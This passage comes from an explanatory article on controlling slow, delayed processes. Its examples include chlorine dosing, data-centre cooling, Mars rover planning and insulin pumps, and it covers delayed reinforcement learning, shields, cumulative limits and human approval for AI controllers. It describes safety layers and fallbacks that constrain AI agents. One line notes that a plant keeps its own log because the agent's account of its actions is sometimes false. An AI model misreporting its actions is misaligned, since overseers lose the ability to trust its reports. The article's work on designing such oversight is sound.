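Engineers usually add a penalty for large changes. In the simplest version, the controller chooses a single cut $c$ to minimise

$$(\hat{x} - c)^2 + \lambda c^2$$

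where $\hat{x}$ is the predicted error and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The best choice is $c = \hat{x}/(1+\lambda)$, so the correction gain is $1/(1+\lambda)$. With no penalty the gain is 1, which was unstable when the model had the wrong delay. With $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.5, which is just stable. A penalty that an engineer may have added to reduce wear on the pump therefore also protects against errors in the model.

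The calculation can easily include limits on the equipment. The linear calculation with a gain of 0.6 planned to remove chlorine from the water, but a controller that includes the pump's lower limit will never do so.

### Delayed observations in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the present state and the next action are enough to predict what happens next. A late reading breaks this assumption. If the chlorine reading is 1 too high, the program should lower the dose when no changes are pending, but leave it alone when a cut of 1 is already on its way. A program that receives only the reading can't distinguish the two situations.

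The standard remedy is to treat the last reading and the pending actions together as the state. With a delay of $d$ steps, the enlarged state is

$$(s_{t-d},\; a_{t-d},\; a_{t-d+1},\; \dots,\; a_{t-1})$$

where $s$ is a state and $a$ an action. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, considered late observations, actions that take effect late, and costs that arrive late. They showed how to convert a process with such delays into one without delays that differs only in its number of states. They gave one result for constant delays and another for random ones.

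The number of enlarged states grows exponentially with the delay. With $S$ possible readings, $A$ possible actions and a delay of $d$ steps, there are $S \times A^d$ of them. Suppose the waterworks distinguishes 20 chlorine levels and allows five changes of dose. A delay of three steps gives 2,500 states, and five steps give 62,500. If the AI acted every minute, so that the delay was 30 steps, there would be about $2 \times 10^{22}$. A program cannot try them all, so it has to generalise from a tiny fraction.

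Many of these states call for the same action. If the process is predictable, a reading of 0.5 with a pending cut of 0.2 means the same present error as a reading of 0.3 with nothing pending. Lee, Kim and Han (2026) proved in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* that when actions have fully predictable results, a program can merge all histories that lead to the same predicted state without losing the best policy. Merging them leaves no more states than there would be without the delay.

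Their practical method relies on the missing information eventually arriving. It matches each recorded action with the state in which the program actually took it, and trains a policy on these realigned records as if there had been no delay. It then trains a second policy, which has to work with late readings, to agree with the first. Lee and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks. The table shows the average scores for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, which scored 8,608 with no delay.

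| Delay in steps | Ignoring the delay | Adding pending actions to the state | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −276 | 2,131 | 5,226 |
| 10 | −281 | 946 | 4,551 |
| 20 | −262 | 111 | 4,089 |

Adding the pending actions restores the missing information but leaves the program with too much to learn. With a delay of 20 steps, it learned almost nothing. Lee and colleagues' method had the best score in all six tasks at that delay, though an older method sometimes beat it at shorter delays. The scores are averages over all of training, so they reflect both learning speed and final performance.

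The method assumes a fixed delay, so by itself it would not handle a main where the water takes 30 minutes by day and 50 at night. It also performed worse when the results of actions were less predictable. With a delay of ten steps, random errors of 10% in the actions reduced its scores by 16% to 35% across the five tasks tested.

Other methods predict the present state explicitly. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) describes predicting forward from the last observed state one step at a time, which avoids enlarging the state. But each step starts from the previous prediction, so errors can accumulate. The paper's own method instead forecasts the missing states directly.

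*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) reviews these approaches and several others. Programs with a learned memory don't need an engineer to choose how much history to keep, but they are harder to train. Developers can also vary the delay during training so that the program learns to handle a range of them. The review lists long delays and proofs of stability among the unsolved problems.

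### Simulating an action before taking it

A language-model agent can run a simulator to predict the results of its actions before it takes them. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five language models control the temperature in a box about half a metre wide by setting a heater and a fan every minute. They gave the two best, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, a simulator that could calculate the results of a plan over the next ten minutes.

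Without the simulator, Qwen often overshot and undershot the target and ran the fan for long periods. Adding the simulator made the temperature smoother and reduced the use of both the heater and the fan. Qwen's average error was only 0.086 °C even without the simulator, so the main gain was in smoothness and energy use. Because the simulator assumed that the heater and fan took effect immediately, the experiment supports looking ahead in general but is weak evidence about long dead times.

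The simulator was wrong at first. It used the heater's rated power and the fan's rated airflow, and it assumed that the air was evenly mixed, although the air was hottest near the heater. Østensen and colleagues had to replace the rated values with estimates from recorded data before the predictions were good enough to use.

In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents propose a response when the system detects a fault in a plant, and every proposal must be tested in a simulator. Ordinary software then checks the simulated result against the plant's limits. If the plan fails, the agents receive the reasons and try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a conventional fallback takes over.

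Vyas and colleagues tested two small models on a simulated chemical reactor with three kinds of fault. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable plan in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Most of GPT-4o-mini's failures came when the cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, where it succeeded in only four of ten runs. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten, typically after about two rejected proposals. A run counted as a failure whenever the fallback had to take over, even if the reactor kept operating, so the results measure how well the agents plan and understate how often the whole system kept the plant running.

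The runs took less than a minute on average, which would be fast enough for the waterworks. But the plant was itself a simulation, and the researchers assumed that the simulator used for testing represented it well. They note that the simulator can test a plan only against faults that engineers have already modelled.

### Learning from records when there is no simulator

Building an accurate simulator can be impractical. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a program on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. The program set the cooling units' fan speeds and water valves every five minutes, without simulating each action first. The researchers tested candidate programs on recorded data before letting any control the equipment.

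The data centre's operator then allowed the program to control four cooling units in each room, later six, and finally all ten or eleven. The program ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. It used 14% to 21% less cooling energy per unit of energy used by the servers than the existing PID controllers did. The researchers observed no violation of the 25 °C limit on the air supplied to the servers.

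This is some of the strongest evidence that a learned controller can work on real, slow equipment, but the researchers did not measure how well the controller handled delay. They also averaged each command with the previous four, which made the control smoother but meant that each action was based on commands that were ten minutes old on average.

The records came from conventional controllers, so they covered only a narrow range of actions. This is dangerous because a program that searches for the best action will favour any action whose value it overestimates, and it has the least data to correct such errors for untried actions. Zhan and colleagues therefore penalised actions that differed greatly from the recorded ones. On a small test installation of 22 servers, two competing learned controllers saved energy but let the temperature exceed the limit.

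### Planning a drive on Mars

A signal takes about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the people who plan a rover's drive cannot steer it by remote control and see the result only afterwards. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), AI planned the routes for two drives by the Perseverance rover, one of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and one of 246 metres two days later. Anthropic's Claude models used pictures from orbit and slope data to choose waypoints, the places where the rover takes up new instructions.

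Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the people who reviewed the plans made only minor changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples beside one narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route there more finely.

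The change matters because sand can end a mission. The Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out. A simulation tests a plan against the terrain in its data, whereas the reviewers had an additional source of data. Perseverance could also use its own cameras to steer around obstacles between waypoints. Engineers usually have hours to check a planned drive, but a waterworks responding to contamination may have only minutes.

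### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a model is least reliable in unusual conditions, when errors are likely to matter most. Engineers fit models mainly to normal operation because most of the data come from it, but a fault, an unfamiliar contaminant or a start-up can change the process itself.

An AI can handle an uncertain delay by predicting a range instead of a single value. Suppose the AI in the waterworks knows only that water takes between 30 and 50 minutes to reach the analyser. It cuts the dose by 1 at 13:00, and the 13:40 reading still shows an excess of 1. If the water took 50 minutes, it was dosed before the cut and the present error is 0. If it took 30 minutes, it was dosed after the cut and the present error is 1. An AI that acts only when both possibilities call for a change will wait. By 14:00 the water at the analyser must have been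 dosed after the cut, and the reading shows no excess, so a second cut was not needed. The drawback is that the AI would also have waited up to 20 minutes before correcting a real second disturbance.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields, programs that block unsafe actions, to delayed observations. A range of possible delays helps only if it includes the actual delay. If a burst pipe slowed the water so that it took 80 minutes to arrive, a range of 30 to 50 minutes would give false confidence.

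Engineers can also choose a controller that tolerates errors in the model. Grimholt and Skogestad describe a design rule that requires an adequate safety margin at every delay in a chosen range, not just at the expected one. In the chlorine example, a gain of 0.3 stays stable whether the water takes 30, 40 or 50 minutes. But when the model is correct, this gain doesn't bring the error below 0.1 until 13:40, an hour later than a gain of 1. The waterworks would accept a slower response every day for protection on the days when the model is wrong.

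Finally, the AI can compare its predictions with the readings as they arrive. The Smith predictor already calculates the difference but treats it as a disturbance to correct, which is how the wrong delay led to a second cut. A separate check could treat a large difference as a warning that the model may be wrong, and then lower the gain, stop further changes or hand control to the fallback. Vyas and colleagues also suggest allowing for ranges of error and recalibrating the simulator during operation.

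In the example with the wrong delay, the reading should have fallen in time for the 13:40 decision but did not fall until the 14:00 decision. The 20-minute difference would let the AI correct its estimate of the travel time. But the warning came 40 minutes after the cut, so it could prevent a second mistake but not one in the original action.

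## Limiting the size, pace and authority of actions

Engineers cannot detect a mistake in the predictive model until the first affected reading arrives, so they also limit what an AI can do in the meantime. They can limit how far one command moves a setpoint, how often the AI acts, and what it may change without a person's approval. These limits work immediately because they apply to commands instead of results, but they don't ensure that a permitted action is right.

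### The checks in a working safety layer

At the Korean air-drying plant, the agent can change a setpoint only through one piece of software, which *Narrow and Deep* calls an invariant safety layer because the same code runs every time. It checks each command in this order:

1. Is the setpoint on the list allowed for this run?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person recently changed a setting in the plant?
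4. Does the change satisfy the plant's own rules for automated changes? These set absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a wait between changes.

If the command passes, the layer writes the new value, reads it back and records the command. It also records refusals, so the plant has a log that does not depend on the agent's own account, which is sometimes false.

An absolute limit keeps a setpoint between fixed bounds. In *ThermoLLM*, Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a language model control a simulated five-zone office and kept each heating setpoint between 12 and 23.25 °C. That limit alone would allow an 11.25 °C jump in one 15-minute step. A step limit prevents the jump but allows many small moves in the same direction. A hold time spaces those moves out, and a cumulative limit caps their total.

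An hourly limit cannot replace the cumulative one. If the waterworks in the illustration allowed changes of up to 0.3 milligrams per litre each hour, an AI with a wrong estimate could add 3 milligrams per litre in ten hours. The cumulative limit also needs a starting point that the AI cannot move. Staff could reset that point, but only after the readings have confirmed the earlier changes.

The Korean plant limited the agent's cumulative change to the supply-air setpoint to 3 degrees, half the permitted range. The agent could therefore warm the test chamber by only about half a degree, no matter how long the evidence took to arrive.

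Badly designed limits can prevent an AI from correcting an error. If a cumulative limit counts movement in both directions, an AI that has used up its allowance cannot reverse a mistake. Counting only the net distance from the starting point avoids this. A hold time needs exceptions for emergency actions, such as closing the supply valve. Engineers have to name those actions in advance, or the AI could bypass every hold by calling its next change an emergency.

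### Fitting all pending actions within the margin

Suppose the waterworks can tolerate a total dosing error of 0.6 milligrams per litre, which is its safety margin $M$. Until evidence arrives, any pending action may be wrong, and they may all be wrong in the same direction. The sizes $|a_i|$ of all pending actions must therefore satisfy

$$\sum_{i\ \text{pending}} |a_i| \le M$$

In the stirred-tank version, an error of 0.5 takes 43 minutes to detect. An AI that acts every 10 minutes can have five actions pending by then, taken from 12:00 to 12:40, so each may be at most 0.12 milligrams per litre.

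Smaller errors take longer to detect. A single error of 0.12 takes about 137 minutes, and the AI acts 14 times in that period. Fourteen changes of 0.12 add up to 1.68, nearly three times the margin. Dividing the margin by 14 instead gives changes of 0.043, which are below the detection threshold of 0.1 and would never show. If each error has to be detectable on its own, no step size satisfies the rule with an action every 10 minutes.

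The AI therefore has to act less often. The table gives the shortest interval between actions, in multiples of 10 minutes, that keeps the pending total within 0.6. The table assumes the AI has a correct model and can subtract the expected effects of its other changes from the readings.

| Size of each change (mg/L) | Time to detect an error | Shortest interval | Most actions pending | Fastest change per hour (mg/L) |
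|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 min | 50 min | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 54 min | 30 min | 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 72 min | 30 min | 3 | 0.40 |
| 0.12 | 137 min | 30 min | 5 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 or less | never | none | no limit | none |

Even with smaller changes, the AI cannot act more than once every half-hour. With changes of 0.12, it adjusts the dose less than half as fast as it could with changes of 0.3, and each error takes more than twice as long to find.

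### Several small errors or one large one

Errors in a series often share a cause, such as a wrong estimate of how much chlorine the water needs, and are then detected sooner. If the AI raises the dose by 0.12 every 10 minutes from noon and every change is wrong, the combined error crosses the detection threshold at about 1:00. By then the AI has made six changes totaling 0.72, which exceeds the margin.

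The AI cannot tell from the reading which changes were wrong. Water dosed at 12:30 is only just reaching the tank at 1:00, so the reading reflects only the first three changes and would be the same whether the later three were right or wrong. The correct remedy could be a cut of 0.36 or 0.72, and the AI would have to wait for more readings to find out which.

Now suppose the AI makes a single change of 0.5 at noon and holds until 12:50. If the change was wrong, the analyser shows this at 12:43, and no other recent action could explain the reading, although a disturbance could. By then the pump has added 43 grams of surplus chlorine, compared with 50 grams in the series of small errors.

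Small steps are safer than one large step when the AI's mistakes are unrelated and harm depends on the peak concentration, because the dose is never more than 0.12 too high if only one of the small changes is wrong. When one wrong belief could affect every action, a large step followed by a hold is easier to diagnose.

The right length for a hold also depends on its purpose. Fifty minutes is long enough to detect an error of 0.5, but at 12:50 the reading shows only 28% of the change's eventual effect. The AI still has to predict the rest, because it would act again too soon if it mistook this for the whole effect.

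Limiting the number of pending actions also makes it possible to prove that a controller is safe. Larsen and Zimmermann proved in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) that if this number is unlimited, no algorithm can always determine whether a safe strategy exists. If the number has a fixed maximum, an algorithm can, although its running time may grow extremely fast.

In one example, a box on a conveyor belt passes a drill and a painting station before it reaches a piston, which has to push it off. The box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each station, and a command to the piston can take effect 22 seconds after the controller issues it. If the controller issues the command when the box reaches the drill, the box will certainly be at the piston when the command takes effect. If the time at each station instead ranges from 6 to 10 seconds, no strategy is certain to work.

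### Shields

Unlike a fixed limit, a shield calculates which actions are safe in the current situation. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual construction. Engineers model control as a game between the controller and its environment, and mark some states as unsafe. An algorithm then removes every action after which the environment could force the system into an unsafe state at any later point. If the AI proposes a removed action, the shield replaces it with a safe one. Other shields give the AI a list of safe actions before it chooses.

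The algorithm has to look ahead because a state can be safe now and still lead inevitably to harm. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe when parked but not at high speed. Their shields can limit speed and acceleration as well as position. A shield can limit speed by comparing the car's current position with each possible next one, but it needs the last two positions to limit acceleration. They proved that a shield with less memory could not guarantee these limits in general.

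Late readings deprive the shield of the current state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore store the last observed state $s$ and a queue of the actions taken since, $a_1$ to $a_d$, where $d$ is the delay in steps. The set of allowed actions is

$$\xi_d(s;\,a_1,\dots,a_d) = \bigcap_{s'} \xi_{d-1}(s';\,a_2,\dots,a_d)$$

Here $s'$ stands for each state that could follow $s$ after the action $a_1$, and $\xi_0$ is the set of actions allowed when there is no delay. The symbol $\bigcap$ keeps only the actions found in every set, so an action passes only if it is safe in every state the plant might now be in. The algorithm, which Cano Córdoba sets out in his thesis, also removes actions that would later leave the shield with no safe choice.

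In the waterworks without the tank, suppose the amount of chlorine the water needs can drift by up to 0.1 milligrams per litre every 10 minutes, and the dose has to stay within 0.6 milligrams per litre of the right value. The AI uses the last reading and its own pending changes to predict that the dose is now 0.1 too high. The possible error in this prediction grows with every drift that has not yet appeared in the readings, and the shield must also allow for the next drift.

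| Delay | Possible present error (mg/L) | Changes the shield allows (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | −0.6 to +0.4 |
| 3 steps, as by day | −0.2 to 0.4 | −0.3 to +0.1 |
| 5 steps, as at night | −0.4 to 0.6 | −0.1 only |
| 6 steps | −0.5 to 0.7 | none |

At five steps, the shield leaves the AI no choice of action. At six, no controller can guarantee staying within the limit, so the waterworks would need evidence that arrives sooner, steadier source water or a wider margin.

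Cano Córdoba measured this loss of freedom in a simulated grid where a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. With a shield that gave the robot a list of safe moves, a delay of three steps reduced the robot's average score from 50.1 to 30.2 and raised the number of shield interventions from 117 to 182 per game of 2,000 steps. Shields that replaced unsafe moves intervened less often, but the robot scored lower.

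In driving simulator tests with delays of up to 1.5 seconds, the shields prevented every collision and made the car brake earlier as the delay grew. Because the model divided continuous speeds and distances into coarse steps, the car occasionally reached states for which the shield had no allowed action, but no accident followed.

Longer delays also make a shield harder to compute. For two cars at a crossing, the calculation took 1.5 seconds without delay and 167 seconds with a delay of three steps. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of steps in the delay. A hold time can keep the calculation manageable, because the same delay spans fewer steps when the AI acts less often.

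The guarantee covers only what the model includes. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that his shields can be too cautious, and that their behaviour is undefined when the real system enters a state the model treated as unreachable. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the need for an exact model. Its shields learn a range of probabilities from samples and, with high confidence, keep the system safe under the worst of them. More samples allow better performance. But a range of probabilities does not help if the model omits a possibility. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded program may still break its safety rule if the model's structure differs from reality. An unmodelled contaminant in the waterworks would be such a case.

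### Google's safeguards in 2018, and newer ones

Google combined several kinds of limit when it let an AI control the cooling of its data centres. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, explain that an earlier system had only recommended settings, which operators found laborious to carry out. The new one took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the data centre. Google used eight safety mechanisms, one of which was a double check of each action against constraints. The table lists the two checks separately, along with other measures that Gasparik and colleagues describe, including a narrow operating range:

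| Safeguard | When it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence | Before the action | The AI is confident and wrong |
| Software in the cloud checks the action against the operators' constraints | Before the action | The action is wrong but breaks no constraint |
| The local control system checks it again against its own constraints | Before the action | The action passes both lists |
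| Google restricts the AI to a narrow operating range | Before the action | A harmful error fits within the range |
| Operators can return control to the on-site rules at any time | Usually after evidence arrives | Harm occurs before they notice |

The narrow range limited the savings, but the system's improvement in cooling efficiency over the earlier baseline still grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

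Newer systems combine similar measures. The Korean plant adds cumulative limits and hold times, the program tested with Trane had its own fallback, and Zhan and colleagues' program gained control of a data centre's cooling units in stages. In staged expansion, evidence from earlier actions determines how much authority the AI gets next. The other measures work without waiting for results.

### What a human approver adds

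In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advise companies to limit how much AI actively controls industrial equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and latency. The latency concern is that the AI or its network connection may be too slow for the equipment, and waiting for human approval adds further delay.

Another passage, more relevant to verification lag, warns that when an AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI changes the control logic itself, the guidance recommends safety thresholds or alternative sensors that bring in a person.

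Like a supervisor, an approver who sees only the AI's readings may add very little. Suppose 2% of the AI's proposals are wrong, and the approver can't tell which ones from the readings. Rejecting one proposal in ten then removes right and wrong proposals at the same rate, so 2% of the approved ones are still wrong. If other information lets the approver catch half of the wrong proposals, and the approver mistakenly rejects 2% of the right ones, the share of approved proposals that are wrong falls to about 1%.

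Waiting for approval can also destabilise a stable loop. If approval takes 20 minutes and the AI keeps making proposals every 10, the delay in the waterworks without the tank rises from three steps to five, the same as at night. A correction gain of 0.3 then makes the loop unstable, and the dose starts to swing even if the approver agrees with every proposal. The waterworks could prevent this by making each proposal expire when a new reading arrives, or by having the AI recalculate it on approval.

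A 50-minute hold would also cut the number of proposals the approver receives in an eight-hour shift from 48 to about ten, which would give the approver time to look for evidence that the AI does not have.

A person may be most useful when the AI reaches a limit. In the series of wrong 0.12 changes, a cumulative limit of 0.6 would block the sixth change at 12:50, about ten minutes before the analyser showed anything wrong. The block would give staff a reason to test the source water before they let the AI go further. It would not prove that the AI had made a mistake, because contamination may really require more chlorine.

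### Handing over too late

CISA's guidance also recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, triggered when the AI's output is unsafe or its performance falls below a set threshold. If the threshold depends on the physical result, the trigger is delayed as long as the telemetry is. With the 0.5 overdose, the fallback would start at 12:43, seven minutes before the first misdosed water reached a customer. An operator who needed 20 minutes to understand the situation would not take effective control until after that water had arrived.

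The fallback also takes over while earlier actions are still taking effect. If it holds the last setpoint, it keeps any wrong dose in place. A conventional feedback controller can instead correct an error that the AI has already corrected. Suppose the AI restores the correct dose at 12:43 and staff then switch to the fallback. The chlorine readings keep rising until about 1:13 because overdosed water is still arriving from the main. A controller that lowers the dose by 30% of the measured excess every 10 minutes, with no record of the AI's correction, would cut the correct dose by 0.24 milligrams per litre by 1:20. Customers who had received too much chlorine would then receive too little.

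The waterworks can reduce this risk by giving the fallback the list of pending actions so that it can predict their effects. A prepared response, such as closing the supply valve, does not need this prediction, but it still has to start early enough to take effect.

The waterworks could use triggers that don't depend on the result of an action, withdrawing the AI when a reading expires, when the flow leaves the range for which engineers tested the AI, or when the safety layer refuses several commands in a row. The Korean researchers used the last trigger, and the software then restored the original setpoint. Restoring it took one command, but because the chamber had a three-hour time constant, roughly 37% of any warming would have remained three hours later.

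## Automated insulin delivery as a worked case

Automated insulin delivery combines prediction, limits and a fallback in a device that people wear every day. It is mainly used to treat type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar). High glucose damages blood vessels over years, while very low glucose can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. Researchers judge these systems mainly by "time in range", the share of the day a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). They also report time below 70, which is low, and below 54, which is dangerous.

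A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and an algorithm uses the readings to calculate doses for an insulin pump. The pump delivers a continuous background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and high readings. Most users still have to tell the system when they are about to eat.

### The drug is slower than the sensor

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where it arrives later than in the blood. Diffusion into the sensor and software smoothing add further delay. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* puts the usual delay at 8 to 10 minutes but mentions reports of up to 45. *Measurement delay associated with the Guardian® RT continuous glucose monitoring system* (Wei, Lunn and colleagues, 2010) found a median delay of 15.8 minutes in 12 children and adolescents who wore an older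 sensor.

Insulin's delay is much longer than the sensor's. Aspart, a common fast-acting type, begins to work after about 15 minutes and lasts three to five hours, according to *Proteomic Changes to the Updated Discovery of Engineered Insulin and Its Analogs*. In *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes*, Ruan, Thabit and colleagues (2017) used 12 weeks of home records from 32 adults on automated delivery to estimate how long fast-acting insulin takes to reach its strongest effect. The average was 79 minutes, about eight times the usual sensor delay.

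A model in *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* gives the fraction of a dose that has yet to act after $t$ minutes. If $\tau$ is the time of strongest effect, the fraction is

$$R(t) = e^{-t/\tau}\left(1 + \frac{t}{\tau}\right)$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 75 minutes for a particular person, and one unit of insulin eventually lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. Suppose also that the algorithm can distinguish a difference of 15 mg/dL from noise, and the sensor is 10 minutes late. A dose that is one unit too large then has a verification lag of 92 minutes, and a dose half a unit too large has a lag of 162 minutes. A sensor with no delay would shorten these lags only to 82 and 152 minutes.

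Ruan and colleagues found that people with slower insulin action spent less time in range (a correlation of −0.64). This doesn't prove that the delay was responsible, because heavier people also tended to have slower insulin action. A randomised trial, *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, tested the effect directly. Eighteen adults ate a meal without a bolus on two occasions, leaving insulin dosing to the algorithm. Over eight hours, time in range averaged 49.3% with the faster insulin and 39.9% with the standard one, but the difference could have been due to chance.

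### One lunch, with and without a count of earlier doses

The simplest pumps model insulin on board (IOB), the part of earlier doses that has yet to act, as declining in a straight line. In an example from *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump*, a pump set to a four-hour insulin duration counts 5 units on board two hours after a 10-unit bolus and subtracts them from any correction it suggests.

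*AIDCare*, a design for a dose calculator that clinicians supervise, combines the count with a dose limit. With its symbols changed, the formula is

$$\text{dose} = \min\left(D_{\max},\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{C}{r} + \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{s} - \text{IOB}\right)\right)$$

Here $C$ is the grams of carbohydrate in the meal, $r$ is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, $G$ is the glucose reading, $s$ is the fall in glucose that one unit causes, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest permitted dose.

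Suppose the person in the illustration has a glucose level of 110 mg/dL, which is the target, and eats 75 grams of carbohydrate at noon. One unit of insulin covers 12.5 grams, so the pump gives 6 units. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* reports that two controllers gave about the same dose for a simulated 75-gram meal. The lunch alone would eventually raise glucose by 300 mg/dL, and the insulin alone would lower it by the same amount, so the dose is exactly right. But glucose still rises at first, because the effect of the food peaks after 40 minutes and that of the insulin after 75.

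Two controllers can each add a correction every hour. The first uses the formula. The second ignores insulin on board but sizes each correction to remove only 30% of the excess. Both round doses to the nearest 0.1 unit and receive readings 10 minutes late. The table compares the true glucose level, in mg/dL, under each controller.

| Time | Lunch insulin still to act (units) | Glucose with IOB counted | Correction with IOB ignored (units) | Glucose with IOB ignored |
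|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 6.0 | 110 | none | 110 |
| 12:30 | 5.6 | 144 | none | 144 |
| 1:00 | 4.9 | 185 | 0.4 | 185 |
| 2:00 | 3.1 | 208 | 0.6 | 204 |
| 3:00 | 1.9 | 184 | 0.4 | 169 |
| 4:00 | 1.0 | 156 | 0.1 | 124 |
| 5:00 | 0.5 | 136 | 0 | 88 |
| 6:00 | 0.3 | 124 | 0 | 65 |
| 7:00 | 0.1 | 117 | 0 | 51 |
| 8:00 | 0.1 | 114 | 0 | 43 |

At 1:00 the sensor shows 173. Removing the excess would take 1.3 units of insulin, but 4.9 units already given have yet to act. The first controller therefore adds nothing all afternoon, and glucose returns towards the target without a correction. By 4:00 the second controller has given 1.5 units to correct an excess that the lunch dose would have removed anyway. Glucose then falls below 70 at about 5:45, almost two hours after the last correction and nearly five hours after the first.

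Diabetes specialists call this insulin stacking, and players in the beer game make the same mistake. A low correction gain did not prevent it here, and a faster sensor would not have either, since the corrections would still have added up to 1.5 units with no sensor delay. The calculation leaves out the body's own defences against low glucose and anything the person does about it, so glucose might fall less in practice.

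The accuracy of the insulin-on-board count depends on the assumed duration of insulin action. The PID study gives a possible range of two to eight hours and warns that a setting shorter than the true duration raises the risk of low glucose. According to *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, there is no agreed standard, and many patients and clinicians enter times that are too short. If the pump in the illustration were set to a straight-line decline over three hours, it would count no insulin on board at 3:00, when 1.9 units had yet to act. It would then suggest an unnecessary correction of 1.6 units.

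Hospital staff who give insulin by hand can use a hold time instead. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*, from September 2026, recommends a correction only if more than three hours have passed since the last dose of fast-acting insulin. In the model above, 31% of a dose has yet to act after three hours, so the wait reduces stacking but does not rule it out. An algorithm that accurately tracks the insulin still to act can give doses much more often.

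### Stopping the pump early enough

A pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so its strongest response to falling glucose is to stop delivery. Suppose the person needs 0.8 units of basal insulin an hour to keep glucose steady. Stopping the pump for an hour will eventually leave glucose 40 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise have been, but only about 3 mg/dL of that difference appears by the end of the hour, because the withheld insulin would have acted slowly.

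If the second controller stops the pump when the sensor shows 70, just before 6:00, glucose still falls to about 54. If it stops the pump at 4:00, when glucose is still 124, and keeps it off until 6:00, glucose stays above 80. Predictive suspension algorithms similarly stop basal delivery when they forecast low glucose, without waiting for a low reading. *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia* makes the general point that forecasts must come early enough to allow a correction while glucose is still in range.

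The user can raise glucose faster by taking sugar. In the illustration, 15 grams would raise it by 60 mg/dL, more than enough to prevent the low. Some experimental systems also deliver a second hormone, such as glucagon, so that the pump can raise glucose as well as lower it.

Announcing a meal is a form of feedforward, because it lets the pump act before glucose rises. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, trained a neural network to recognise meals from their effects, so that users wouldn't have to announce them. Detection took 25.9 minutes on average. In the illustration, giving the 6 units 26 minutes late would raise the peak from 209 to 246 mg/dL. The network also missed about one meal in six, and about one in six of the meals it reported had not happened. False reports are more dangerous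 than missed meals, because insulin can't be withdrawn once it has been delivered.

### The US regulator's guidance on delay

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses these problems in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). This guidance covers all devices that measure a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines, and its recommendations are not binding. It lists delays within the device among the hazards. FDA also recommends that manufacturers establish how long the body takes to respond, and how much that response varies between patients and in the same patient over time.

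The guidance suggests limits on the size of a dose, its rate of change and the total over time. The total should include whatever "has been delivered but the body has not yet responded to", which is a general description of insulin on board.

In one of the FDA's examples, a clinical study tested a rule that changed an infusion once an hour, but a device applies the same rule more often. The manufacturer should consider how the faster pace affects safety. Because of the stability limits on correction gain, a rule that is safe at one interval can overshoot at a shorter one.

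The guidance also covers fallback modes. If a sensor becomes disconnected, for example, the device can alert the user and continue treatment at a preset level, which for an insulin pump would be the usual basal rate. The device should show how much drug it has already given, and ask about any manual doses before it resumes automatic control. These steps record pending actions both when automatic control stops and when it resumes. However, a preset rate is not always a safe state. If the second controller in the illustration lost its sensor at 4:00 and returned to the basal rate, glucose would still become dangerously low that evening.

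A closed-loop device can also hide a patient's deterioration by giving more and more of a drug to hold a measurement steady, so the usual alarm never sounds. The FDA therefore recommends displaying past and present doses, which can reveal oscillation as well.

The guidance calls for manufacturers to describe the model, its training and how well the training data represent the intended patients, but it leaves specific advice on machine learning to separate consultation with each manufacturer.

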